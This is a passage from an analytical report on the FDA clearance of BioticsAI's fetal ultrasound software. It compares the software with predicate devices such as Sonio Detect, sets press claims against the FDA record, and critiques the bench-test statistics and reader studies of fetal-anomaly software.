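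Sonio built a separate product around this feature. According to the copy of its first summary at Innolitics, Sonio argued that its software and SonoLyst had the same "clinical outcome", meaning that both labelled images with the correct view and marked quality criteria as found or not found. The phrase therefore refers to image labels, not what happens to patients. BioticsAI used it the same way when it concluded that its software's clinical outcome was similar to Sonio Detect's.

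Sonio also stated that clinical studies were "not necessary to establish the substantial equivalence" of its first version. When Sonio announced in 2023 that its software was the first of its kind, GE already had a related function, SonoLyst, cleared and on the market, although only inside GE's own machines.

BioticsAI argues for equivalence by first comparing the products' intended uses. It calls the two sets of indications "nearly identical", and the main difference is in wording. Sonio's software is meant to "verify" quality criteria, whereas BioticsAI's is meant to "facilitate" their verification by showing its findings to the operator. BioticsAI then compares the technology. Both products use computer vision and run in the cloud, and the company lists only two differences: the makes of ultrasound machine they support and how they connect to the clinic's network. It argues that neither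 difference raises new questions of safety and effectiveness, and offers software checks, simulated use and a bench test as evidence that its product works.

The products differ in more ways than those two. Sonio's second summary, published by the FDA (2024), allows a closer comparison:

| | BioticsAI | Sonio Detect, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | GE | GE, Samsung, Canon, Philips |
| Weeks of pregnancy | 18 to 39 | 11 to 37 |
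| Input | Still images and single frames | Still images and clips |
| Heart planes | Four-chamber view individually, four others under a joint label | Four-chamber view, both outflow tracts and a combined category for the vessel views |
| Limbs | Thigh bone individually, other parts under a joint label | Long bones, hands and feet |
| Quality criteria | Expected structures are present | Expected structures are present and some others are absent |

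The last row matters for checking the angle of an image. Sonio Detect checks that the cerebellum is absent from the transthalamic plane, because its presence would show that the sonographer had tilted the probe too far. BioticsAI looks for the cerebellum only in the transcerebellar plane, so it does not appear to make this check. Sonio also requires two kidneys in the kidney plane, while BioticsAI lists "kidney" without specifying a number.

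None of this undermines the finding of substantial equivalence. A new device may do less than its predicate, and covering fewer planes raises no new kind of risk if users know which planes the product covers. But the FDA's finding does not mean that a hospital can treat the two products as interchangeable. The four clearances in this line also should not be counted as separate evidence about patients, because GE and Sonio relied on similarity and technical tests without clinical studies, and BioticsAI's summary contains no clinical study either.

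### Press claims and the FDA record

Iraola Iribarren's Euronews article combines functions that appear in the FDA's documents with others that do not:

| Euronews | FDA documents |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies such as heart or limb defects | No such function |
| Flags parts of the baby that are missing from the image | Red marks for expected planes and structures that the software did not detect |
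| Suggests adjustments for a clearer view | Red marks, but no advice on how to move the probe |
| Analyses images instantly and in real time | Analysis of saved images, with "No" in answer to "Real Time?" |
| Integrates with existing ultrasound machines | GE machines only |
| Generates a report of all findings | A report of planes and structures, once the clinician confirms them |
| Saves eight minutes per patient | No data on time |
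| "Medical approval" | 510(k) clearance |

The claim about malformations is the most important error because it describes a check of the images as a check of the fetus. A red mark beside "left ventricle" could be mistaken for a warning about the heart, but the same mark appears when the fetus is in an awkward position. Nothing in the summary suggests that the software can tell a normal ventricle from an abnormal one.

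Iraola Iribarren attributes the eight-minute figure to the developers, and it could be right. Bustami told Cure that writing a report by hand takes up to 15 minutes, so a template that fills in automatically could save several minutes. A fair measurement would have to subtract the time clinicians would need to check the marks and correct the wrong ones.

The article also says the clearance confirmed that the product meets performance standards. The FDA compared the software with Sonio Detect, and the summary gives no minimum score that the software had to reach. The clearance shows that the FDA accepted the test results as enough to show equivalence, which is a less exact assurance than meeting a minimum score.

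### Two meanings of "real time"

Iraola Iribarren had some basis for writing that the software works in real time, because BioticsAI states in its description of the device that it helps professionals perform routine examinations "in real-time". But in its table comparing the device with Sonio Detect, BioticsAI lists "No" for both products in the row headed "Real Time?".

The two statements are compatible if "real time" means something different in each. BioticsAI works in real time in the loose sense that it can give results while the woman is still on the examination table, if the clinic sends images during the scan. It does not analyse the live picture continuously as the probe moves, which is the strict sense, because it receives only images that someone has chosen to save. The company does not define the term, but this reading fits the rest of its description.

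The confusing sentence probably came from Sonio's 2023 and 2024 summaries, which use almost the same words. BioticsAI described the timing more precisely than Sonio, writing that clinics submit images during or after the scan rather than "in real-time".

Other products analyse live video, including Fetoly, from the French company Diagnoly. It continuously follows the video stream, checks whether the examination is complete and highlights suspicious findings, according to AuntMinnie's *Diagnoly launches Fetoly fetal ultrasound AI app on iOS*. If a hole between the heart's ventricles is visible for half a second as the sonographer sweeps the probe, software that analyses live video could catch it, whereas BioticsAI's software receives the image only if the sonographer saves it.

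For a completeness check, though, the loose sense may be good enough. A sonographer who learns within a minute that the transcerebellar plane is missing can put the probe back. If the clinic sends the images only after the woman has gone home, she needs a second appointment or the record stays incomplete. The benefit could therefore differ considerably between clinics, depending on when they send the images.

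### Clearance is not approval

Under section 807.97 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012), a finding of substantial equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval of the device". Anything that creates the impression that a cleared device is officially approved because a company has gone through the 510(k) process is misleading and counts as misbranding, which violates US medical device law. The wording was the same in February 2026.

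The FDA's letter to BioticsAI includes a reminder that names this rule. The letters to GE and Sonio include the same reminder, so it was not a reaction to anything BioticsAI had done.

The rule mainly concerns companies that sell devices. The law firm Goodwin's *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022) describes warning letters that the FDA has sent over such claims, and advises companies to review all the language in their marketing materials and websites. A journalist who writes "medical approval" in a headline is not labelling a device, but BioticsAI could violate the rule if it repeated the headline in its own advertising. The body of the Euronews article uses the correct word, "cleared", several times.

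The distinction matters because readers tend to assume that an approved medical product has been shown to benefit patients, but the 510(k) route did not require BioticsAI to show this. A hospital may legally buy and use the software either way.

### The case for the company's wording

BioticsAI can reasonably argue that a completeness check helps clinicians detect abnormalities even if the software never identifies one, because they cannot recognise a heart defect in an image that nobody took. In the Dutch study, missing or poor planes accounted for about half of the missed heart defects, and English hospitals with more detailed protocols found more anomalies early. In *CE Mark Granted to BrightHeart's Prenatal AI Platform* (Hodson, 2026), Laurent Salomon, a past president of ISUOG, also notes that researchers have associated standardised examinations with better detection of congenital anomalies.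 Salomon advises BrightHeart, which sells a competing product, and an association does not prove that standardisation improved detection.

On this view, it is fair to write that the software is meant to help clinicians find abnormalities, as long as the reader understands that the clinicians do the finding. This describes the software's purpose and a plausible way to achieve it. Writing that the software detects malformations would attribute to it a function that does not appear in the FDA's documents.

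Bustami has described the software in both ways. In February 2024 he told Cure that the tool would "localize fetal malformations". By August 2025, while the FDA was reviewing the application, he was emphasizing completeness more. He told Startmate that he wanted every patient to ask whether her hospital was using BioticsAI "to validate the completeness of their screenings", which is close to what the FDA cleared four months later. Startmate's introduction still described a product that helps to "detect and diagnose" abnormalities.

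The Startmate article also changes the meaning of Bustami's best-known statistic. In the Cure interview, half of the patients whose fetus had a malformation were misdiagnosed. In Startmate's version, up to half of the patients diagnosed with an abnormality are diagnosed wrongly, which would make up to half of all diagnoses false alarms. In Cochrane's example of 100,000 fetuses, a single anatomy scan produces 896 correct diagnoses and about 205 false ones, so closer to 19 per cent of diagnoses would be wrong.

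AuntMinnie reported that Sonio obtained a separate clearance for its malformation tool, Sonio Suspect. BioticsAI would also need a separate clearance before selling such a function in the United States. The third version of Sonio's Detect, which the FDA cleared in March 2026, added boxes that show where planes and certain structures are in the image but kept the same indications for use. BioticsAI has not publicly announced a later submission, but one could be under way, since the FDA does not normally disclose applications it is still reviewing.

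## The bench test: how well the software recognises planes and structures

BioticsAI supported its application mainly with a bench test, in which it ran the software on stored images without a clinician. According to the FDA's published summary, the test set contained 11,186 images from 296 patients at a single US site, which used several scanning units and machines. The patients varied in age, ethnicity, body mass index (BMI) and stage of pregnancy. Some were carrying twins, and some of the fetuses had abnormalities.

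BioticsAI did not use these images to train its models or choose their cut-offs. If it had, the results would be a poor guide to performance on new patients, because a model can score well on its training images by learning their quirks.

### The scores

These are the results for images of all qualities:

| What the software had to find | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity (95% confidence interval) |
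|---|---|---|
| 5 body regions | 93.4% (92.9–94.0) | 98.9% (98.8–99.0) |
| 13 planes | 96.0% (95.5–96.4) | 99.7% (99.7–99.8) |
| 12 head structures | 88.1% (87.1–89.1) | 99.1% (99.0–99.2) |
| 9 abdominal structures | 91.9% (90.9–93.0) | 98.3% (98.2–98.4) |
| 9 face structures | 95.8% (95.1–96.5) | 99.1% (99.0–99.2) |
| 2 spine structures | 97.5% (97.0–98.0) | 92.7% (92.1–93.1) |
| 16 chest and heart structures | 92.5% (91.1–93.9) | 98.9% (98.8–99.0) |

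On this test set, the software recognised about 24 of every 25 standard planes and rarely gave an image the wrong plane label. BioticsAI published no result for the thigh bone as a structure, although it tested the software on the thigh-bone plane.

The 96.0 per cent for planes is the simple average of 13 sensitivities, which differ by about ten points:

| Plane | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity |
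|---|---|---|
| Orbits (eye sockets) and lenses | 89.7% (86.3–92.7) | 99.9% |
| Spine, lengthwise | 90.9% (89.1–92.7) | 99.5% |
| Transthalamic (head) | 92.3% (89.9–94.5) | 99.2% |
| Kidneys | 95.3% (92.7–97.3) | 99.8% |
| Thigh bone | 95.5% (94.4–96.6) | 99.2% |
| Bladder | 96.0% (94.0–97.7) | 99.8% |
| Cord insertion | 96.5% (94.7–98.3) | 99.8% |
| Four-chamber view of the heart | 96.9% (95.4–98.3) | 99.7% |
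| Transventricular (head) | 97.5% (96.4–98.4) | 100.0% |
| Upper lip, nose and nostrils | 98.1% (96.8–99.3) | 99.9% |
| Stomach and umbilical vein | 99.0% (98.2–99.7) | 100.0% |
| Transcerebellar (head) | 99.8% (99.4–100.0) | 100.0% |
| Facial profile | 100.0% (100.0–100.0) | 99.9% |

The three head planes are hard for this kind of software to tell apart because they look so alike, as *Challenging DINOv3 Foundation Model under Low Inter-Class Variability* (2025) points out. Of the three, BioticsAI's software had trouble only with the transthalamic plane. It almost never gave the other two labels to the wrong image, so most of the transthalamic images it missed probably got no head-plane label.

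### What poor images do to the scores

BioticsAI also reported the software's sensitivity for structures in "diagnostically acceptable" images alone. The software found 94.8 per cent of head structures in those images, against 88.1 per cent in images of all qualities. For chest and heart structures, the figures were 97.8 and 92.5 per cent. The share of structures missed was therefore more than twice as high for the head, and more than three times as high for the chest and heart, when images of all qualities were included.

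These figures understate the effect of poor image quality, because the all-qualities group includes good images. BioticsAI did not publish the proportion of each. If a third of the head structures were in poor images, the software found only about 75 per cent of the structures in those images.

Some of these misses may be useful. If an expert can just make out a blurred cerebellum, the test counts it as present and scores the software's failure to find it as an error. In the clinic, the same failure produces a red mark that prompts the sonographer to take a better picture. This is a drawback for patients whose fetuses cannot be imaged any better, because their sonographers will keep seeing red marks that another attempt will not clear.

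### One heart plane out of five

The four-chamber view is the only heart plane that BioticsAI tested individually. The company also pooled it with the views of the two outflow tracts, the three-vessel view and the three-vessel and trachea view in a single heart category. The software recognised 91.2 per cent of images in this category (89.5–92.8), its lowest score for any body region.

The other four planes may well be harder for the software to recognise. If four-chamber views made up half of the heart images, and the software recognised 96.9 per cent of them as it did in the separate plane test, it would have recognised only about 86 per cent of the rest. This is a rough estimate because different components of the software produced the two scores.

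ISUOG asks for the other four views to check the great arteries. The left outflow view shows whether the aorta leaves the left ventricle and whether its front wall is continuous with the wall between the ventricles. In tetralogy of Fallot, the two walls are not continuous because the aorta sits over a hole between the ventricles. The right outflow view shows the pulmonary artery leaving the right ventricle and crossing the aorta, whereas in transposition the two arteries usually run side by side. In the three-vessel view, an aorta that is too narrow compared with the other vessels can be a sign of coarctation.

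English anatomy scans missed about a quarter of tetralogy cases and 15 per cent of transpositions, so a tool that reliably flagged a missing outflow view could be valuable. BioticsAI's results do not show how often its software would do this. The structure test includes the aorta, the pulmonary artery and both outflow tracts, but BioticsAI published one combined score for these and 12 other items, including the ribs and lungs.

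Some competitors focus on this task. B-Right Views, from the French company BrightHeart, detects the standard heart views and confirms when the sonographer has captured all of them, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA clears BrightHeart’s AI ultrasound tool*.

### From single images to a whole scan

A sonographer cares less about the score for one plane than about whether the software assesses the whole scan correctly. Suppose she saves one good image of each of the 13 planes. If the software's errors are independent of one another, the chance that it recognises all 13 is the product of the 13 sensitivities:

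0.897 × 0.909 × 0.923 × … × 0.998 × 1.000 ≈ 0.58

In the other 42 per cent of such scans, at least one plane that she did capture would appear in red. On average, the software would miss about one plane in every two scans.

Errors are unlikely to be independent. If a woman's tissue weakens the ultrasound signal, all her images are worse, so the software may make several errors in her scan and none in the next. Such clustering raises the share of scans with no errors. If errors overlapped as much as possible, the software would recognise all 13 planes in 89.7 per cent of scans, which is its lowest sensitivity for any single plane. If no two errors fell in the same scan, the figure would be 47.5 per cent.

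BioticsAI's test set had about 38 images per patient, so sonographers often save more than one image of a plane, and the software needs to recognise only one of them. If every plane had two images and the errors were independent, the chance of recognising all 13 planes would rise to about 97 per cent. That is optimistic, because if a fetus is facing the mother's spine, both images of its eye sockets will probably be poor. Software that analyses video of the whole scan has many more chances to recognise each plane. *Whole examination AI estimation of fetal biometrics from 20-week ultrasound scans* describes a system that classifies every frame of the video and so collects many measurements of each body part.

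Extra images can also make a completeness check miss a forgotten plane. If the sonographer forgets the transthalamic plane, the software has a 0.8 per cent chance of wrongly accepting any one of the other images as that plane, because its specificity for the plane is 99.2 per cent. Over 38 images, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.992³⁸, or about 26 per cent. The missing plane would then appear in green. For a forgotten four-chamber view, the same calculation gives about 11 per cent.

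This calculation spreads the errors evenly over all images, but in practice they probably concentrate on lookalikes, such as a slightly tilted slice of the head. The clinician can also open the chosen image and see that it is wrong. Still, a false red mark mostly wastes time, but a false green mark defeats the purpose of the software, and there can be a fair number of false green marks even when specificity is above 99 per cent.

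BioticsAI could have measured this directly by removing planes from stored scans and counting how often the software detected that they were missing. The company did not publish that result or the share of the 296 patients whose scans the software assessed without error.

### Who set the correct answers

To score the software, someone had to decide which plane and which structures each image showed. BioticsAI does not say in the summary who made these decisions, how many people looked at each image, or how they settled disagreements.

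If a sonographer labelled 3 per cent of the test images wrongly, even perfect software would appear to get about 3 per cent wrong. Labelling can also make the software look more accurate than it is. If the same people labelled the training and test images, the software would have learned their habits, including their mistakes, and its output would match their labels more often than those of experts elsewhere. If the people labelling the test images could see the software's output, they might have accepted it in doubtful cases.

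Doubtful cases are common in this work. Deciding whether a slice of the head is good enough to count as transthalamic, or whether an image is diagnostically acceptable, is partly a matter of judgement. With several independent experts, BioticsAI could have reported how often they agreed, which would show how close 92.3 per cent is to the best achievable score.

### How many fetuses were abnormal

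BioticsAI describes the test set as representative of the intended patients and mentions "presence of abnormalities", but doesn't say how many there were. At the European registries' rate of 23.9 major anomalies per 1,000 births, 296 pregnancies would include about seven. The same number of pregnancies from a hospital that receives many referrals would include more.

Seven cases would be far too few to test the software on malformed fetuses, especially since each might have a different malformation. Even if the software had recognised every plane in all seven, its true failure rate in such fetuses could be as high as about 35 per cent.

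The high specificity for structures does not fill this gap. To calculate it, BioticsAI needed images in which a structure was not visible, and nearly all of these must have come from normal fetuses whose structure was outside the picture. The software's filters rule out the most obvious errors in such images. The task is much harder when an image shows the back of the head in a fetus with no cerebellum, because the surrounding anatomy may suggest that a cerebellum should be there. The software could reach 99.1 per cent specificity on head structures while failing most such cases.

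Whether a red mark might lead a clinician to a malformation depends on how the software performs on these rare images. BioticsAI lists abnormalities among the subgroups it checked, so it presumably has results for them, but it has not published any.

### Missing subgroup results

BioticsAI says it "validated" performance for subgroups by BMI, mother's age, stage of pregnancy, race or ethnicity, twins or single fetuses, and abnormalities, "when appropriate". The summary includes neither the score for any subgroup nor the number of patients in each.

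The software could have a high overall score and still perform poorly for some patients. If it recognised 80 per cent of planes in a tenth of patients and 97.8 per cent in the rest, its overall score would still be 96.0 per cent. In the smaller group, it would miss 20 per cent of planes, five times the overall rate.

Body size is the most likely source of such a gap, because a high maternal BMI can reduce image quality and the software misses more in poor images. Larger women may therefore have more false red marks, longer scans and more requests to come back. How ethnicity would affect an ultrasound image is less obvious, but performance could still differ if one group had few patients in the training data or mostly attended clinics with older machines.

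A claim that the software performs equally well across patient groups would be hard to support with 296 patients, even if BioticsAI published the figures. Suppose one ethnic group had 30 patients, with one image of the eye sockets each, and the software recognised 27. The sensitivity would be 90 per cent, almost the same as the overall score for that plane, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 74 to 97 per cent. Finding no significant difference in such a small group would therefore not be evidence of equal performance.

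Sonio has made a stronger claim than BioticsAI. AuntMinnie's *FDA clears Sonio's AI for prenatal ultrasound software* reports the company's statement that Sonio Detect works regardless of patients' BMI, age and ethnicity. Sonio's FDA summaries also list those subgroups but, like BioticsAI's, contain no results for them.

### Many images from the same patient

BioticsAI calculated its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. A computer draws many random samples from the test data, allowing repeats within each sample, and works out the software's sensitivity on each one. The interval spans the middle 95 per cent of the results.

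The method works properly only if the computer samples whole patients rather than individual images. Images of the same fetus share its position, the mother's tissue, the machine and the sonographer, so 38 images from one woman carry less information than 38 images from 38 women. Sampling images individually treats them as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow. If errors in the same patient had a correlation of just 0.1, 38 images would carry only about as much information as 8 independent ones, and the correct interval would be about twice as wide.

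BioticsAI does not state which method it used, but the widths of the intervals show that it counted images, not patients. If it had counted one result for each of the 296 patients, the interval for the thigh-bone plane would be about 93 to 98 per cent, twice as wide as the published one.

The interval for the facial profile, 100.0 to 100.0 per cent, has no width because it was calculated by drawing new samples from the test results. Those results contained no errors, so none of the samples did either. With 300 profile images and no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

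### Comparison with the tests of Sonio Detect

Sonio used the same kind of test for all three versions of Sonio Detect. The FDA's summary for the first is in the copy at Innolitics, the FDA published the second in 2024, and the third comes from the FDA (2026). The figures below are for second- and third-trimester scans, with sensitivity first and specificity second:

| | BioticsAI | Sonio Detect, first version | Second version | Third version |
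|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images in the test | 11,186 | 17,885 | 36,769 | 22,496 |
| Sites | 1, in the US | 7, in the US, France and Germany | Not stated | Not stated |
| Patients | 296 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Planes | 96.0% / 99.7% (13 planes) | 91.9% / not stated ("some" planes) | 93.7% / not stated (18 planes) | 90.1% / 99.3% (40 planes) |
| Brain structures | 88.1% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 96.3% | 93.4% / 94.9% | 94.1% / 95.1% |
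| Chest and heart structures | 92.5% / 98.9% | 90.0% / 98.2% | 91.9% / 97.6% | 91.4% / 96.3% |

These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the products, because each test used different images and a different list of planes and structures. A product can score a higher average if it covers only the easy planes. The third version of Sonio Detect scored lower on planes than the second, but it had to recognise 40 of them, including difficult ones such as the palate and the corpus callosum, a band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain.

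For brain structures, BioticsAI's software missed more structures than its predicate did, but also falsely reported fewer. The difference may simply reflect the companies' choice of cut-offs, since a stricter cut-off lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. Differences in the poor-quality images tested may also explain part of the gap.

The test designs differ most clearly in the number of sites. Sonio's first test drew on seven clinics in three countries and machines from three makers, while BioticsAI's had one site and one maker. Sonio's test therefore sampled more of the variation that a product meets in use. However, BioticsAI disclosed the number of patients and reported separate scores for acceptable images, which Sonio did not do in any of its three summaries.

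None of the Sonio summaries identifies the people who set the correct labels either. The first two use Wilson confidence intervals, which treat every image as independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow. These omissions are therefore normal for this type of device, but they still make the results harder to interpret.

Sonio has shown that a company can disclose more. The conference abstract *Performance of AI for Automatic Detection and Localization of Fetal Ultrasound Views* (Morisset, Amabile and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of software that the FDA had not cleared, using 34,001 images from 69 centres in the United States, Europe and Africa. Eighteen expert sonographers set the correct labels for the images. Four of the five authors work for Sonio.

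### How such models perform at new sites

BioticsAI's test images were separate from its development data, but the company does not state whether both came from the same site. If they did, the test measured how the software handles new patients at a clinic whose images were used to develop it. Other clinics may have different machines, settings and scanning habits. This matters in practice because BioticsAI was already rolling out its product in Australian hospitals by August 2025, according to Startmate.

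Research on similar models shows that their performance at a new site can range from unchanged to much worse. In *Benchmarking Ultrasound Foundation Models for Fetal Plane Classification*, Barrientos, Du and Dvornek (2026) trained seven models on 7,129 Spanish images to sort images into six categories, such as brain, abdomen and thigh bone. They then tested the models on 5,271 other Spanish images and 450 images from 100 African patients.

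The models had already learned from large collections of pictures. USFM had seen more than two million ultrasound images, FetalCLIP about 208,000 fetal images with captions, and ResNet50 only everyday photographs. The researchers adapted each model in two ways, by retraining all of it or by training only a new final layer. Some of the results were:

| Model | Part trained on Spanish images | Accuracy on Spanish images | Accuracy on African images |
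|---|---|---|---|
| USFM | All | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| ResNet50 | All | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| FetalCLIP | All | 84.5% | 60.7% |
| FetalCLIP | Final layer | 93.2% | 97.6% |
| ResNet50 | Final layer | 82.1% | 55.3% |

Scores on images from the same source as the training data did not reliably predict which model would do better on images from elsewhere. The fully retrained ResNet50 beat FetalCLIP with only its final layer trained on Spanish images, but scored six points lower than it on African ones. FetalCLIP ranked either best or worst on the African images, depending on how the researchers had trained it.

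The African test was easier in one respect. It had only four categories, and every image showed a standard plane, whereas a third of the Spanish images were labelled "other". This may explain some of the gain in the models that improved, and it makes the falls in the other models more striking, since they happened on an easier test. Both tests were much simpler than BioticsAI's because they treated all views of the brain as one category.

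Rejecting images that are nearly right seems to be the harder part. *Beyond Benchmarks of IUGC* (2026) describes a competition in which teams had to separate standard from non-standard planes in ultrasound videos recorded during labour. No submitted method got more than 80 per cent right, and accuracy fell further on images from hospitals that had contributed little data. Scans in labour show different anatomy, so the 80 per cent figure does not apply to the anatomy scan. However, checking an anatomy scan for completeness involves the same kind of decision whenever a sonographer saves a slightly tilted slice.

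*A multicentre benchmark dataset for comprehensive landmark-based fetal ultrasound biometry*, which presents 4,513 images from four sites and seven types of machine, reports that models trained on images from several centres measured fetuses much more accurately in settings absent from their training data. BioticsAI has not disclosed how many sites supplied its training images. If there were many, its software may work well elsewhere, but only a test at a second site would show whether it does.

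### Why the FDA accepts bench tests for this task

The FDA did not publish its reasoning, but the case for accepting a bench test here is fairly strong. Experts can tell whether an image shows the cerebellum, for example, by looking at it, so a company can measure the software's accuracy without following pregnancies or waiting for a diagnosis after birth. The test also resembles real use more closely than it would for a product that guides the probe, because this software receives stored images in the clinic too.

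The clinician can check the answer in the same way and correct it. The FDA had also cleared Sonio Detect on this kind of evidence. To demand a trial from BioticsAI, the agency would have needed a reason to think the company's software raised new questions.

The argument depends on clinicians checking, even when they are busy. BioticsAI lists among its quality measures simulated-use testing, in which people normally try out a product in realistic conditions, but it has published no results from it.

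## Reader studies of software that flags abnormalities

BioticsAI published test results only for its software working alone, but the makers of two other fetal ultrasound products also measured how physicians perform with theirs. The FDA cleared BrightHeart's Fetal EchoScan in November 2024 and Sonio Suspect in February 2025. Both products flag abnormal findings. In both makers' reader studies, physicians identified more of them with the software than without it.

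The FDA cleared BioticsAI's software only to recognise planes and structures. Its users never see warnings like the ones in these studies, so the results are not evidence about BioticsAI. They do show what flagging software can achieve in a test, and what BioticsAI would probably have to demonstrate before selling the function that Iraola Iribarren described in Euronews.

### A rule written for cancer software

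The FDA regulates both products under section 892.2060 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers software that helps doctors judge whether a lesion looks cancerous. The agency created the category in July 2017, according to the notice that added it to the code (FDA, 2020). The eCFR's *§ 892.2060 Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* lists mammography, X-rays, CT and magnetic resonance as examples of the images involved and does not mention fetuses.

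Fetal software came under the rule because of the predicates its makers used. BrightHeart's predicate for EchoScan was EchoGo Pro, which looks for signs of coronary artery disease in ultrasound images of adult hearts under stress. Sonio's predicate for Suspect was Koios DS, which assesses breast lesions and thyroid nodules. Both companies argued that the change in patient population raised no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the FDA agreed.

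The rule comes with special controls, requirements that the FDA sets for one type of device. The maker must show that its software "improves reader performance in the intended use population". It must also test the software on its own, and include enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each.

In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt this category and three similar ones from 510(k) review under certain conditions. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, one of the reasons was that the agency had put on hold every application for one type of diagnostic software that it eventually cleared over several years, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. This suggests that FDA reviewers examine such tests closely.

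### Sonio Suspect

Sonio Suspect analyses stored images. It identifies the plane, finds the structures in it, and checks whether any are absent, out of place or an unusual size. For each finding on its list, it displays "suspected", "not suspected" or "can't be analysed", and the physician can override the result. In a four-chamber view, it checks for a missing ventricle, an imbalance between the ventricles, and a heart on the wrong side. A small hole between the ventricles is not on the list, so the software does not flag one even if it is plainly visible.

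Sonio first ran the software alone on 8,745 images from 1,115 exams at 75 sites. The summary published by the FDA (2025) gives an average sensitivity of 93.2 per cent (91.6–94.6) and a specificity of 90.8 per cent (89.5–92.0).

In the reader study, 13 US physicians assessed 750 images from 287 exams at 47 sites. Five were specialists in maternal-fetal medicine, six were obstetrician-gynaecologists and two were radiologists. Each physician read every image twice, once with the software and once without, at least 28 days apart. Because the same physicians read the same images both ways, differences between physicians, or between easy and hard images, don't distort the comparison. The gap makes the physicians less likely to remember their earlier answers.

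The readers stated whether they saw an abnormal finding and how confident they were. Sonio used these answers to calculate the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A reader who guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect reader scores 1.

The average AUC rose from 0.689 without the software to 0.909 with it, according to the results table in the FDA's copy of the summary. The summary's text gives the higher figure as 90.0 per cent, which looks like a misprint for 90.9 because 90.0 does not fit the stated improvement of 21.9 points. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), the journal article on the study, also contains both figures. Some of its authors work for Sonio.

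The results varied between the eight findings:

| Abnormal finding | Software alone: sensitivity / specificity | Readers' AUC without software | Readers' AUC with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great vessels in the wrong position | 87.7% / 93.3% | 0.616 | 0.872 |
| One of the three vessels absent or an unusual size | 95.9% / 81.5% | 0.736 | 0.904 |
| A ventricle absent, or the two out of balance | 90.0% / 81.7% | 0.742 | 0.916 |
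| Heart on the wrong side | 96.1% / 95.8% | 0.616 | 0.906 |
| Abdominal organs on the wrong side | 99.3% / 99.3% | 0.696 | 0.953 |
| Stomach abnormally large, or not visible as a single bubble | 88.0% / 96.4% | 0.840 | 0.955 |
| Cavum septum pellucidum (a fluid-filled space near the front of the brain) absent | 91.1% / 92.5% | 0.567 | 0.884 |
| Corpus callosum absent | 97.6% / 85.9% | 0.646 | 0.899 |

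The first row includes signs of transposition and tetralogy of Fallot. Without the software, the readers were not much better than chance at spotting these signs in a still image. They improved considerably with it, although the software's sensitivity was lowest for this finding.

### Where the improvement came from

With the software, the readers' sensitivity across all findings rose from 54.2 to 88.5 per cent and their specificity from 80.7 to 87.9 per cent. Their time per image fell from 40 seconds to 23. Readers who become more willing to report abnormalities normally catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. Here false alarms became less common, so the software did more than make the readers more willing to report abnormalities.

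Part of the improvement may have come from knowing what to look for. Morisset and colleagues did not tell the readers which eight findings counted, so in the unaided session a reader could check a four-chamber view for a hole between the ventricles without thinking to check which side the heart was on. The software showed the relevant findings for that view on the screen. A printed list of the eight findings might have provided some of the same benefit, but the study did not include a group of readers with such a list.

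The readers' baseline performance was also low. They saw single still images, without the video or the rest of the exam, and Morisset and colleagues acknowledge that this made the task harder than most real scans. All the readers were qualified to interpret fetal ultrasound, but some of them did not mainly do fetal scans, and the researchers did not test their skills beforehand. The baseline AUC of 0.567 for an absent cavum septum pellucidum, a standard landmark in the brain, suggests that the readers performed worse than a good clinic would in routine practice.

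When the readers used the software, they mostly adopted its answers. Agreement among the readers rose from 0.26 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. With its help, their sensitivity and specificity were both slightly lower than the software's own in the bench test. The comparison is rough because the image sets were not identical, but there is no sign in it that physicians using the software did better than the software alone.

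The readers often followed the software when it was wrong, accepting 76 per cent of its false alarms and 70 per cent of its misses, according to Morisset and colleagues. The share of false alarms that readers rejected appears as 23, 24 and 30 per cent in different places in the article, but even the highest figure means they accepted about 70 per cent. They were better at rejecting false alarms about the ventricles than about the position of the great vessels, perhaps because anyone can compare two chambers once a flag draws attention to them.

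### Suspect inside ultrasound machines

On 4 June 2026 the FDA cleared a version of Suspect that manufacturers can build into their own ultrasound machines. Sonio had rewritten the program in the programming language C++ without changing the model or its cut-offs. On the same bench test, the new version had a sensitivity of 92.5 per cent and a specificity of 90.4 per cent, according to the FDA's summary (2026). The review took four weeks, and Sonio did not report a new reader study.

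The bench test is good evidence that the rewritten program gives nearly the same answers, but weaker evidence that physicians will respond to them the same way, because each machine's manufacturer designs the screen that displays them. A busy physician may ignore a small grey label but trust a flashing red box too much, even when both convey the same result. The manufacturer is responsible for validating the finished machine.

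### Fetal EchoScan

EchoScan examines only the heart, but it uses video clips from the whole exam instead of single images. It checks for eight findings, including a hole at the centre of the heart, an artery that sits over both ventricles, an abnormal relationship between the outflow tracts and a difference in size between the ventricles. Flagging a size difference could help detect coarctation. Dutch sonographers often had signs of coarctation in their stored images but did not recognise them. The software is for pregnancies with one fetus at 18 to 24 weeks, and the clips must include interpretable four-chamber and outflow views.

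In BrightHeart's reader study, seven obstetrician-gynaecologists and seven maternal-fetal medicine specialists read 200 exams with and without the software, at least 30 days apart. The results in the FDA's copy of the company's summary match those in the peer-reviewed paper in *Obstetrics & Gynecology*, *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Software to Aid in the Identification of Ultrasound Findings* (2025):

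| Measure | Without EchoScan (95% confidence interval) | With EchoScan (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.825 (0.741–0.908) | 0.974 (0.957–0.990) |
| Sensitivity | 78.2% (68.6–87.8) | 93.5% (89.2–97.8) |
| Specificity | 75.9% (63.0–88.7) | 97.0% (94.9–99.1) |
| Reading time per exam | 274 seconds | 226 seconds |

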